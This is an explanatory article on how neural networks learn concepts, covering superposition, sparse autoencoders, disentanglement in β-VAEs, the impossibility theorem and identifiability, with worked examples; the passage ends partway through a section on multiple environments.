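# Interpretability and stability of concepts learned by general-purpose learning systems

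## What a learned concept is, and what it means for one to be stable

A general-purpose learning system is a computer program that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote for one task. The best-known examples are large language models, which learn to continue text and can then translate, write code and answer questions. To predict its data well, such a system has to draw distinctions, such as those between French and English or between a bank that lends money and the bank of a river. These distinctions form during training without anyone supplying them, so people who want to understand or control the system have to look for them afterwards. The distinctions they find may not make sense to a person, and training the system again may not produce the same ones.

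### From training to activation vectors

Almost all such systems today are neural networks, which are built from a sequence of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of adjustable numbers (the weights), applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. One common nonlinear function, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. The list that a layer computes for one input is its *activation vector*. Each position in the list is a neuron, though researchers mostly use that word only when the list comes directly from a nonlinear function. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the layers add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream, so an activation vector taken from the stream late in the network is the sum of everything earlier layers added to it.

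Training begins with random weights. The training program feeds in examples, scores the errors in the network's predictions with a formula called the loss, and shifts each weight slightly to lower the score. It repeats this a very large number of times. The loss contains no term for concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, observes that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

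### Sorting, latent variables and directions

A *concept* is a distinction that a learner draws and can use across many inputs. It need not have a name in any human language. Several more precise definitions exist, and they differ slightly.

The oldest view is that a concept sorts things. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, counts a learner as having a concept when it can decide fairly well what the concept applies to. Having the concept *metro*, for example, means accepting the systems of Munich and London and rejecting a bus route. Mathematically, such a concept is a function from inputs to yes or no, or to a degree. This view is too broad, because any grouping is such a function. Otsuka (2024), in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, recalls an objection dating back to the nineteenth-century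 philosopher Hermann Lotze, that one could abstract away the differences between cherries and raw meat and arrive at "red juicy food", a category few people would need.

A statistician would treat a concept as a *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity that a model posits to explain what it observes. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) study a very small example in which two hidden variables, shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue), generate each input, with some noise added. A learner has the concept of shape if something inside it tracks the shape variable. Its *ontology* is the full set of latent variables it uses to describe its world. The experimenters know the right answer in this example because they set the variables themselves. Nobody sets them for ordinary text, and Joshi, Mueller and colleagues point out in *Causality is Key for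 Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) that interpretability researchers have no true concept labels to check against.

A concept can also be a *direction* in the space of activation vectors. In the classic illustration, the arrow from "queen" to "king" runs nearly parallel to the arrow from "woman" to "man". Yang and colleagues turn this into a measurement. Take the average activation vector for red squares and subtract the average for red circles, which gives a shape arrow. Do the same with the blue objects. If the cosine of the angle between the two arrows is 1, shape has a single direction whatever the colour. If it is lower, then a probe (a small classifier that reads a concept from activation vectors) will make more mistakes on blue objects when its makers fitted it on red ones. For a simple linear network they solved the course of training exactly, and the alignment of the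 two arrows ends at

alignment = (1 − √(ν₁ν₂)) / (1 + √(ν₁ν₂)).

Here ν₁ and ν₂ measure how strong the interaction between shape and colour is relative to shape alone, ν₁ in the inputs and ν₂ in the training targets. The alignment is 0.6 when both are 0.25, and it reaches 1 only when one of them is zero. In a deep image network that the same authors trained on pictures of three-dimensional shapes, the alignment levelled off well below 1. A concept can therefore be perfectly clean as a latent variable without having a single direction.

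### More concepts than dimensions

The *linear representation hypothesis* generalises from the cases that do work. It holds that an activation vector h is approximately a weighted sum of concept directions:

h(x) ≈ s₁(x)v₁ + s₂(x)v₂ + s₃(x)v₃ + …

Each v is a fixed direction and each s is the strength of that concept on the input x. One can measure a concept by projecting the vector onto its direction, and strengthen it by adding more of that direction. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of this idea, in which all concepts work this way, from a weak version, in which some do. The weak version has good support, since linear probes succeed for many concepts and adding a single direction to the activations can change a model's behaviour in the intended way. The strong version faces counterexamples, including concepts that lie along curves. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage,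 Hume and colleagues, 2022) still gives a reason to expect a good deal of linearity. A neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum, so it can pick out a direction in one step, while a nonlinear encoding would require extra layers.

*Superposition* is the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than their space has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones can grow exponentially with d. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a toy network trained to compress five quantities into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When all five were usually present, the network learned to represent only the two most important. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it represented four, arranged in pairs with opposite directions. At 90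 per cent, it represented all five, and their directions formed a pentagon.

The five concepts, A to E, are arranged as a regular pentagon. The table gives each direction's coordinates on the two neurons and the reading from projecting onto that direction.

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading if only A is active | Reading if A and C are active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
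| B | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| C | −0.81 | 0.59 | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| D | −0.81 | −0.59 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| E | 0.31 | −0.95 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

With only A active, B and E also get a reading of 0.31, although neither is present. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and applying ReLU leaves only A, at 0.69. But when A and C are active together, B gets the highest reading, and the same steps leave only B, which is absent. If each concept is present one time in ten, independently of the others, two or more coincide on about 8 per cent of inputs, and a network may do better overall by accepting those errors. The scheme depends on concepts rarely being active together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) note in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that research has mostly studied superposition in this idealised setting, where concepts are sparse and uncorrelated. Real concepts, such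 as *beach* and *sunburn*, tend to occur together.

### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

Neuron 1 in the table takes a positive value for A, B and E. If those were tax law, birdsong and cricket, the inputs that activate neuron 1 would be a mix of unrelated subjects. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a layer with more concepts than neurons must have some. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two concepts in a layer of two neurons could lie along the diagonals, perpendicular to each other, and each neuron would still respond to both.

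Researchers currently disagree about how far superposition explains real networks. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most neurons that appear to do a jumble of jobs have grown outwards from one job into neighbouring ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which contains neither. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, counted separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, but grants that the figure depends on what counts as one job.

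Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output rather than which inputs activate them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both when a prompt asks who wrote the last of the four Gospels and when it asks about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, although the two prompts have little in common. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the sampled cases.

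The number of neurons needed to explain a prediction also matters. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that zeroing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the expert layers of one model raised its loss by only 2.9 per cent. In reply, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models at the same 2.9 per cent increase in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons (in the Gemma 3 family it fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent), but the largest Gemma 3 needed about twenty times as many per word fragment as the smallest. Neurons may well be better units than their reputation suggests, but explaining a single prediction still takes more of them as models grow.

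### How a sparse autoencoder works

The method that grew out of the superposition hypothesis leaves neurons aside and searches for the directions. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activation vectors of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector h of length d into a much longer list z:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b)

The length of z is usually a whole multiple of d, so a layer of 512 numbers with a multiple of 8 gives 4,096 entries. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector as ĥ = W_dec z, which is the weighted sum of the linear representation hypothesis over again. Each column of W_dec is a direction, and the matching entry of z is its strength on this input. Such a pair is a *feature*, a candidate concept, and the full set of directions is the *dictionary*. (Usage varies: Barez and colleagues reserve "feature" for structures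 that also affect the model's behaviour.)

Training lowers the average, over many activation vectors, of

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second adds up the absolute values in z, weighted by λ, which pushes the SAE to leave most entries at zero. Counting the nonzero entries would measure sparsity more directly, but the count has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient-based training can't use it. The SAE could reduce the sum without becoming sparser by shrinking every entry of z and lengthening the columns of W_dec to compensate, so researchers fix each column at length 1. The penalty still pushes strengths down even for features that are plainly present. Newer designs avoid this with a different sparsity rule. A Top-k SAE keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero, with k commonly between 32 and 150. At k = 32, fewer than 1 per cent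 of the 4,096 entries are active at a time. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature.

Features are named after training, when a person or, more often, another language model reads the inputs on which a feature is strongest and proposes a description. Training favours accurate reconstruction with few active features, regardless of whether a person would recognise those features or the original network uses them. Joshi and colleagues stress that even a dictionary full of interpretable features may not be the only one that fits.

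### Grue

Different concepts can fit the same data equally well. The best-known example is a riddle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1955. *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* (2019) applies a version of it to machine learning. In that version, an object is *grue* if it is green to those who observe it before some future time t and blue to those who observe it after. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, but the two statements imply different colors for the first emerald observed after t.

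Whether *green* or *grue* is a compound with a date in it depends on which words a speaker starts with, so this is not a reason to dismiss *grue* as artificial. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) repeats Goodman's argument for this. A speaker who grew up with *grue* and its partner *bleen*, which means blue before t and green afterwards, would define *green* as "grue before t, bleen afterwards".

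A learner's loss on past data is the same for both concepts. Freiesleben similarly argues that the best possible predictor has fixed values only for inputs that have some chance of occurring, and can take any value elsewhere. The same problem arises with ordinary concepts. A network trained to tell wolves from huskies can learn to rely on the snow in the background, because *wolf* and *animal in front of snow* agree on such training photographs and differ only on other cases, such as a wolf on grass. The network's inductive bias, meaning its architecture, its starting weights and the way training changes them, determines which concept it learns. People have biases too, and good prediction alone does not make a network's biases match theirs. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) locates the riddle more in the world than in human concepts, since concepts that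 cut "against the grain of the world" make the world's behaviour cumbersome to describe. If so, there is some reason to hope that learners that favour short descriptions will end up with similar concepts, though this is far from proven.

### Kinds of stability

A concept is stable under a change if the learner still has it after the change, so "stable" means little unless the change is specified. Stability *across training runs* means that the concept reappears when the data, architecture and training procedure stay the same and only the seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights, is different. Stability *under further training* means that a network keeps the concept as it goes on learning, for instance when a company adapts it to medical text. Stability *across learners or world models* is the most demanding kind, because the architecture, the data or the whole ontology may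 differ, as between a physicist who explains heat as a fluid and one who explains it as motion.

A concept can be stable in one of these ways and not in another. Further training starts from the existing weights, so it tends to keep what the model has already learned, while a fresh run starts without any of it. Shone and Dunlap report in the second part of their study that adapting a model reuses neuron functions from its original training.

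Measuring stability also requires a rule for when two concepts are the same. Researchers can compare directions before and after further training, since the axes carry over, but not between separate training runs. Elhage and colleagues point out that applying an arbitrary invertible transformation to a model's word vectors, and undoing it in the weights that follow, produces a model that behaves identically but has completely different vectors. Researchers can instead compare how two concepts sort a shared set of inputs, but Goodman's problem applies here too, because concepts that agree on every test input may still disagree elsewhere. Measured stability is therefore always relative to the chosen inputs. If two learners have different ontologies, the evidence may also fit more than one translation between their concepts, as the philosopher W. V. Quine argued about human languages.

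Instability can also come from the tool used to extract the concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained with its own random seed, so two SAEs trained on the same network may produce different dictionaries. If they do, the instability is in the SAEs, and the network's own concepts may or may not be unstable too.

### Readable, used and stable

Freiesleben calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. Whether the network uses the concept is a separate question. For a network to represent a concept, Freiesleben requires that some part of the network become active on instances of the concept, and that removing or altering that part take away or change the concept's role in the prediction.

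Joshi and colleagues show the gap between these with refusal, the behaviour in which a chatbot declines a harmful request. If a probe on some layer predicts very accurately whether the model will refuse, then refusal can be decoded from that layer. But the layer might not contribute to the refusal, since an earlier layer could encode something else that drives both the refusal and the activations here. Testing this requires an *intervention*, which means overwriting the activations and checking whether refusals become more or less frequent. Even a clear effect would show only that changing this layer matters under the conditions tried. It would not establish that the layer is the mechanism, or that the effect would hold up against a new kind of attack.

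Stability is also independent of readability. Image classifiers learn faint texture patterns that predict the label but that people cannot make out or name. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* discusses these patterns, which the field calls "non-robust" features. Tiny changes to an image that exploit them in one classifier often fool classifiers with different starting weights or architectures, which suggests that many of the patterns recur across networks and so are fairly stable.

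SAEs commonly learn features that are easy to interpret but not stable. Barez and colleagues describe how a feature that responds to words starting with S can fail to activate on "short", because a more specific feature for that word has absorbed part of its direction and the sparsity penalty favors activating one feature over two. Which words the feature misses depends on the other features in the dictionary, and SAEs trained with different seeds can learn substantially different features from the same data. A second SAE might well have a feature with the same label that misses different words.

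## Disentanglement: one dimension for each factor of variation

Before researchers searched for concepts inside trained networks, many of them tried to train networks that would represent each concept, such as an object's size or brightness, at its own position in the activation vector. Anyone could then read a concept from its position, and a second training run would give the same concepts, though possibly in a different order.

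### Changing one factor at a time

Research on disentanglement assumes that each observation x is generated from a few latent variables z₁, …, z_d, called factors of variation. In Shapes3D, a benchmark of computer-drawn scenes, the factors are the object's size, shape and colour, the colours of the wall and floor, and the viewing angle. The network receives only the images and computes a representation r(x). That representation is *disentangled* if changing one factor changes exactly one dimension of r(x).

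Disentanglement differs from statistical independence. Two dimensions are independent if the value of one gives no information about the value of the other, which anyone can check without knowing the factors. Disentanglement relates the dimensions to the factors, and it can hold even when the dimensions are dependent. For example, *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) points out that hair length and gender are different concepts that go together in most collections of portraits. A representation with one dimension for each would be disentangled, but the two dimensions would be correlated. The survey *Disentangled Representation Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports that most models and metrics are nevertheless based on a definition that includes independence.

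The survey also gives a more formal definition based on symmetries. It splits the possible changes to the world into groups, such as movements and colour changes, and requires each part of the representation to respond to only one group. Under this definition, a part may have several dimensions.

Scoring a representation requires the true factors, so nearly all the benchmarks are synthetic. A common score is the Mutual Information Gap (MIG). For each factor z_k it takes the two dimensions that hold the most information about that factor, and averages the normalised difference:

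MIG = average over k of [I(r_first; z_k) − I(r_second; z_k)] / H(z_k).

I is mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H is the factor's entropy, its total uncertainty. The MIG is 1 if, for each factor, one dimension determines its value and no other dimension holds any information about it. However, a single dimension that encoded two factors would still score 1 for both. Modularity and DCI Disentanglement instead measure whether each dimension depends on only one factor. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores test whether a classifier can identify which factor was held fixed across a batch of images.

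In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) found systematic differences between these scores. The scores also assume that there is one correct list of factors. In *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019) object that colour can be split into hue, saturation and brightness or into red, green and blue, and that a model that learns one split scores lower if the benchmark uses the other.

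### The variational autoencoder and its penalty

Most attempts have used the *variational autoencoder* (VAE). Like a sparse autoencoder it has an encoder and a decoder, but it compresses its input into a short list of numbers instead of expanding it into a long one. For each dimension j the encoder outputs a mean μ_j and a variance σ_j². The training program draws a random number from the normal distribution with that mean and variance, and the decoder rebuilds the image x̂ from the numbers drawn. The loss for one image is

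L = ½‖x − x̂‖² + β · ½ Σ_j (μ_j² + σ_j² − log σ_j² − 1).

The second term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the encoder's output with the *prior*, in which every dimension is an independent standard normal (mean 0, variance 1). A dimension adds no penalty when μ_j = 0 and σ_j² = 1 for every image, but then it carries no information about any of them. To carry information, it has to differ from the prior, which adds a penalty.

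An ordinary VAE has β = 1. In 2017 Irina Higgins and colleagues introduced the β-VAE, which sets β higher. There were two reasons to expect this to disentangle the factors of variation. First, the dimensions of the prior are independent, so a heavier penalty pushes the encodings, taken over the whole dataset, towards independence. Second, if the true factors are the most compact description of an image, a network that can encode only limited information should end up using them. Raising β also makes reconstruction worse, often visibly blurring the images.

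Later variants, such as FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, penalise *total correlation*, the KL divergence between the joint distribution of the dimensions and the product of their marginal distributions. It is zero exactly when the dimensions are independent. All these methods encourage independence in the hope that it will produce disentanglement.

### A rotation that leaves no trace

The simplest counterexample needs two factors. Let size z₁ and brightness z₂ be independent standard normals, each measured from its average, and define

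u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

The variables u₁ and u₂ each have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Because they are jointly normal, zero covariance means they are independent, so they are again two independent standard normals. A decoder that receives them can recover size as (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and brightness as (u₁ − u₂)/√2, then draw the same image as before. Every image therefore has the same probability as under the original factors.

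Yet each of the new variables mixes both factors. An object of size 2 and brightness 0 has u = (1.41, 1.41), and enlarging it to size 3 changes both numbers to 2.12. The total correlation of u₁ and u₂ is zero, the best possible score, but their MIG is also zero, the worst possible, because the two hold equal information about size. That "size" sounds more basic than "size plus brightness" doesn't justify preferring it, because size is the mixture if we start from u₁ and u₂, just as *green* is a compound for a speaker who grew up with *grue*.

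### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the same can happen with almost any independent factors. If z consists of d > 1 independent factors whose joint distribution has a density, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but almost everywhere a change in any single factor changes every component of f(z).

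The proof turns the general case into the rotation above:

1. A function g replaces each factor by its percentile, so that every factor becomes uniform between 0 and 1.
2. A function h replaces each percentile by the matching value of a standard normal. So far nothing has mixed, because g and h treat each factor separately.
3. An orthogonal matrix A, with no zero entries, multiplies the result. Orthogonality keeps the components independent standard normals, and the lack of zeros makes each one depend on every factor.
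4. The inverses of h and g return everything to the original scales and distributions.

Altogether, f(z) = g⁻¹(h⁻¹(A h(g(z)))). To show that suitable matrices exist, let A = I − 2vvᵀ, where v is a vector of length 1 whose first entry is √α and whose other entries all equal √((1 − α)/(d − 1)). For any α between 0 and ½, no entry of v is 0 or √½, so no entry of A is zero. Each α gives a different matrix, so there are infinitely many. In two dimensions, α ≈ 0.146 gives the rotation of size and brightness, apart from the order of the coordinates and one sign.

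This construction works even if the original factors are not normally distributed. Suppose size and brightness are uniform, and an object is at the 84th percentile for size and the 50th for brightness. Step 2 converts these percentiles to 1 and 0, the rotation changes those values to 0.71 and 0.71, and step 4 converts them to the 76th percentile on both new variables.

Suppose a method finds a representation that is perfectly disentangled with respect to z. If the true factors were f(z) instead, the distribution of images would be the same, but the representation would be completely entangled with respect to those factors. A method that receives only images therefore cannot determine whether the factors are z or f(z), even with unlimited data. The result must depend on the method's inductive bias, and that bias has to suit the data.

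### Twelve thousand models

In practice, β-VAEs often did seem to disentangle, so Locatello and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained 12,600 models, one for each combination of six VAE-based methods, seven datasets, six regularisation strengths (the weight on each method's extra penalty, such as β) and 50 seeds. All the models had the same architecture and ten latent dimensions.

The choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variance in the disentanglement scores, averaged over datasets and metrics. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59 per cent, and the remaining 41 per cent came from the random seed. A run with a poor setting and a good seed often scored higher than one with a good setting and a bad seed. A heavier penalty on dependence between dimensions generally made the values sampled from the encoder less correlated, but it made their means, which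 people use as the representation, more correlated.

Because luck matters so much, users need a way to recognise good runs, but the experimenters found none that worked without labels. Reconstruction error, the KL term and estimated total correlation showed no consistent relation to the disentanglement scores. The experimenters also chose settings by their scores on one dataset, using labels, and reused them on another dataset picked at random. These settings matched or beat randomly chosen ones in 59.3 per cent of trials, and in 54.9 per cent when the metric changed too.

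Duan and colleagues replied with a selection method that needs no labels. They argued that disentangled VAEs resemble one another while entangled ones differ, so they ranked each model by how well its dimensions matched those of models trained with other seeds. On dSprites and Shapes3D, two benchmarks with full labels, these rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.54 with those from label-based metrics, or 0.60 in a version that compares models across settings. This is respectable, given that the label-based metrics correlated with each other at 0.67. But a single good model among bad ones gets a low score, and models that find only some of the factors often score higher than models that find them all. The method treats stability as evidence of disentanglement, which works only if something in the training method favors the true factors.

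Researchers had also expected disentangled representations to let later tasks be learned from fewer labelled examples. Locatello and colleagues tested this by predicting the factors from each representation and dividing the accuracy reached with 100 labelled examples by the accuracy reached with 10,000. More disentangled representations did not reliably have higher ratios. They warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, since few of their models had disentangled the factors well. Their follow-up paper, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), lists later reports of benefits for fairness and abstract visual reasoning. Duan and colleagues found that a reinforcement-learning agent reached 90 per cent success in about 66 per cent fewer steps with the models they ranked best than with those they ranked worst.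 Disentanglement may well help with some tasks, but these experiments give little support to the idea that it generally reduces the need for labelled data.

### The structure that a β-VAE exploits

The theorem covers arbitrary data, and its proof allows any decoder, however contrived. Images of real objects may be more constrained, as the 2019 paper acknowledges: "real world generative models may have a certain structure that could be exploited". The commentary repeats that the theorem does not account for such structure. So the interesting question is what structure a β-VAE uses, given that the KL divergence from the prior looks the same in every direction.

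Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced the effect to a design choice made for convenience. The encoder outputs a separate variance for each dimension and no correlations between them. Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, works out the linear case, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose one unit of size changes an image by 3 and one unit of brightness changes it by 1, in perpendicular directions in pixel space, with pixel noise of variance 1. The ideal encoder's precision (one divided by the variance) is then 1 + 9 = 10 for size and 1 + 1 = 2 for brightness. In the rotated variables u₁ and u₂, the ideal precision matrix has 6 on the diagonal and 4 off it, so their errors are correlated. An encoder with separate variances can't express that correlation, and at β = 1 the loss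 is ½ log(36/20) ≈ 0.29 per image higher than in the unrotated variables. Training therefore favours the unrotated solution. If size and brightness both changed the image by 3, any rotation would do equally well.

A β-VAE separates factors that change the image by different amounts and in perpendicular directions. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, tested how much it depends on these conditions. They trained a network to add a faint pattern to every benchmark image, designed to give an entangled encoding a lower loss, without changing the factors. On Shapes3D, the β-VAE's average MIG fell from 0.60 to 0.09. Random noise of the same strength left it at 0.66, and a non-VAE method that uses the order of images in time was unaffected by the pattern. Much of the β-VAE's success on benchmarks therefore depended on images that happened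 to suit it. Whether photographs or sentences also suit it is an open question.

Simon and colleagues used the same images but gave a β-VAE a more flexible encoder, which can express correlations and so can fit the independent prior better. If independence were responsible for disentanglement, scores should have risen. Instead, average scores fell on both datasets and on all five metrics. On Shapes3D, DCI Disentanglement averaged over ten seeds fell from 0.53 to 0.18, though the ordinary β-VAE's scores had a standard deviation of 0.30, so some of its runs were probably no better than those with the more flexible encoder.

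### Disentanglement in 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly studies which assumptions make unsupervised disentanglement possible. Simon and colleagues prove that the factors can be recovered, even when they are dependent, if they act on the observation in perpendicular directions and can occur in every combination, along with some technical conditions. This is consistent with the 2019 theorem, which makes no such assumptions about the data. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, instead assume, roughly, that the process behind the data distorts distances only a little. They get competitive benchmark scores from a plain autoencoder followed by independent component analysis, a classical method that rotates data until its coordinates are as independent as possible. More convincingly, the same method separated biological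 differences from laboratory artefacts in a large model of cell microscopy images.

However, assumptions about distance can fail on very simple pictures. In *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology*, Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams (2026) consider an object whose hue and size vary independently. Changing the hue alters every pixel of the object, while changing the size alters only its edge. As the object grows, the effect of hue increases in proportion to the object's width, but the effect of size increases only with the square root of the width. At four times the width, the ratio of the hue effect to the size effect doubles, and no fixed choice of units can cancel that change.

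Hue also runs in a circle, from red through green and blue back to red, so a single number that tracks it must jump somewhere. In the β-VAE they trained, the dimension most associated with hue covered only an arc of the circle, and which arc depended on the starting image. The model's average scores did not reveal this failure, because they were close to those of a method given the right geometry in advance. Part of the problem is the definition of disentanglement as one dimension per factor. The definition based on symmetries suits circular factors better because it allows a factor several dimensions.

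Other researchers rely on supervision, or on knowing the factors beforehand. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) measures how well a linear probe can recover geometry from networks that model atoms, after removing everything that chemical composition predicts linearly. The training task mattered more than whether the architecture had rotational symmetry built in. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) reports strong results on both attributes and whole objects, but its method has no guarantees and assumes that the designer knows which kinds of factor to separate. The paper describes a gap between methods that have guarantees but work only on simple datasets and methods like its own. That gap is serious for a general-purpose learner, whose factors nobody can list.

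Research on large models has also relaxed the requirement of one dimension per factor. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) examines what representations a model needs in order to recognise familiar concepts in combinations absent from training, such as a person on top of a cat. It considers linear classifiers that learn from a small subset of the combinations. They must classify all the others correctly and give the same probabilities whichever valid subset they learned from. Ten yes-or-no concepts, for example, have 1,024 combinations, and one kind of valid subset has only eleven: a starting combination and ten more that each change one concept. Under standard training, these requirements force each representation to be a sum of one vector per concept, and changing one concept must shift the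 representation in a direction perpendicular to the shift from changing any other. The image models CLIP, SigLIP and DINO partly have this structure, and those with more of it do better on unseen combinations.

The perpendicular directions do not have to line up with the axes. After the rotation of size and brightness, size is still a direction, halfway between u₁ and u₂, and a probe trained on labelled examples would find it as easily as before. But someone without labels would not know which of the infinitely many directions to look at.

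## Identifiability: the assumptions that make a learned concept unique

Rotating the pair of factors, size and brightness, changes both values without changing the probability of any image, so a learner trained only on images cannot determine which pair generated them. Identifying the pair uniquely requires a further assumption about the factors or a different kind of data.

### What it means for an answer to be unique

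A statistical model is a set of probability distributions, one for each setting θ of its parameters. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model *identifiable* if

P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ implies θ₁ = θ₂,

so that no two settings predict the same data. A coin that lands heads with probability θ is identifiable, since enough tosses reveal θ. They contrast it with a program that imitates a coin by drawing a hidden number from a normal distribution and reporting heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads then depends only on the mean divided by the standard deviation. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives the same tosses as a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4, and no cleverer estimation method can tell them apart.

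Neural networks never meet this strict definition, because swapping two neurons along with their weights leaves the output the same. Researchers therefore ask whether a representation is unique up to some class of changes.

| Unique up to | What can still differ between two solutions | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering and rescaling | The order, sign and units of the dimensions | Each factor has its own dimension, on the same scale apart from units |
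| Reordering and reshaping | Also the shape of each scale, such as size or its cube | Each factor has its own dimension |
| Blocks | Any invertible mixing within a group of dimensions | Which group belongs to which variable |
| A linear map | Any invertible linear mixing of all dimensions | Which concepts a linear probe can read |

Which of these is good enough depends on the purpose. *Identification of Nonlinear Latent Hierarchical Models* (2023) identifies only blocks, because its method needs one vector per variable and the arrangement within that vector doesn't matter. According to the paper, separating single components generally requires extra assumptions, such as sparsity or data from several distributions.

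Nelson and colleagues add a tolerance ε and distinguish agreement between runs from agreement with the truth. A representation is *statistically* identifiable if any two solutions f and f′ that minimise the loss satisfy ‖f − h(f′)‖ ≤ ε for some allowed change h. It is *structurally* identifiable if every solution comes that close to the true factors. A method that returned the same mixture of size and brightness on every run would be stable but would fail to recover them as separate factors.

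Disentanglement is a property of one learned solution, whereas identifiability is a guarantee about every solution that fits the data. A β-VAE run can be disentangled by luck even though the model is not identifiable, and a model can be identifiable up to a linear map even though every dimension mixes several factors. Identifiability also does not make a concept interpretable. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) point out in *All or None* that their theory of parallel directions in language models applies to any strings. The step from "1fv0sywi" to "eq2op3te" could be parallel to the step between two other nonsense strings, and this parallel would be as much a fact about the model as the one between "easy"/"easiest" and "lucky"/"luckiest".

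### Independent component analysis

The classical positive result concerns linear mixtures. Suppose n sensors record n independent sources, and each sensor picks up a weighted sum of them. The recordings are then x = As, where s is the vector of sources and A is an invertible matrix. *Independent component analysis* (ICA) searches for a linear map that makes the outputs independent again. It fails when the sources are normally distributed, because independent normal variables scaled to equal variance stay independent under any rotation, so ICA can't distinguish the sources from rotated versions of them. If at most one source is normal, ICA recovers the sources up to order, sign and scale. Hyvärinen and colleagues credit the original proof to Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s and give a shorter one.

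Let g₁ and g₂ be the logarithms of the densities of z₁ and z₂. The log density of the rotated coordinates is g₁(z₁) + g₂(z₂), with z₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and z₂ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2. If u₁ and u₂ are independent, the mixed second derivative of this sum must be zero everywhere:

½ [g₁″(z₁) − g₂″(z₂)] = 0.

Since z₁ and z₂ vary separately, both second derivatives must equal the same constant. A log density with a constant second derivative is a parabola, which makes the distribution normal. With any other smooth density, the rotated coordinates are dependent, and ICA can detect the dependence. Uniform factors also become dependent when rotated. Their values fill a square, and the rotation stands the square on its corner, so when u₁ is at its maximum, u₂ can only be zero.

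A flexible decoder removes this advantage. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe a construction that Darmois published in 1952. Given two observed variables x₁ and x₂, let v₁ be almost any smooth function of them. For each data point, let v₂ be the percentile of x₂ among all points with the same v₁. Percentiles are uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the value of v₁, so v₁ and v₂ are independent. Stretching v₁ and v₂ separately can then give them any distributions, including those of the true factors. Nonlinear ICA therefore has far more wrong solutions than rotations of the true factors alone. The impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues is a variation on the same idea.

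### A second environment

Now suppose the images come from two environments, and each image the learner receives is labeled with its environment. In the first environment, z₁ and z₂ both have variance 1. In the second, objects vary more in size, so z₁ has variance 4 while z₂ still has variance 1. The rotated coordinates in the second environment each have variance (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, and their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so their correlation is 0.6. Assuming that the coordinates are independent in both environments therefore rules out the rotated ones.

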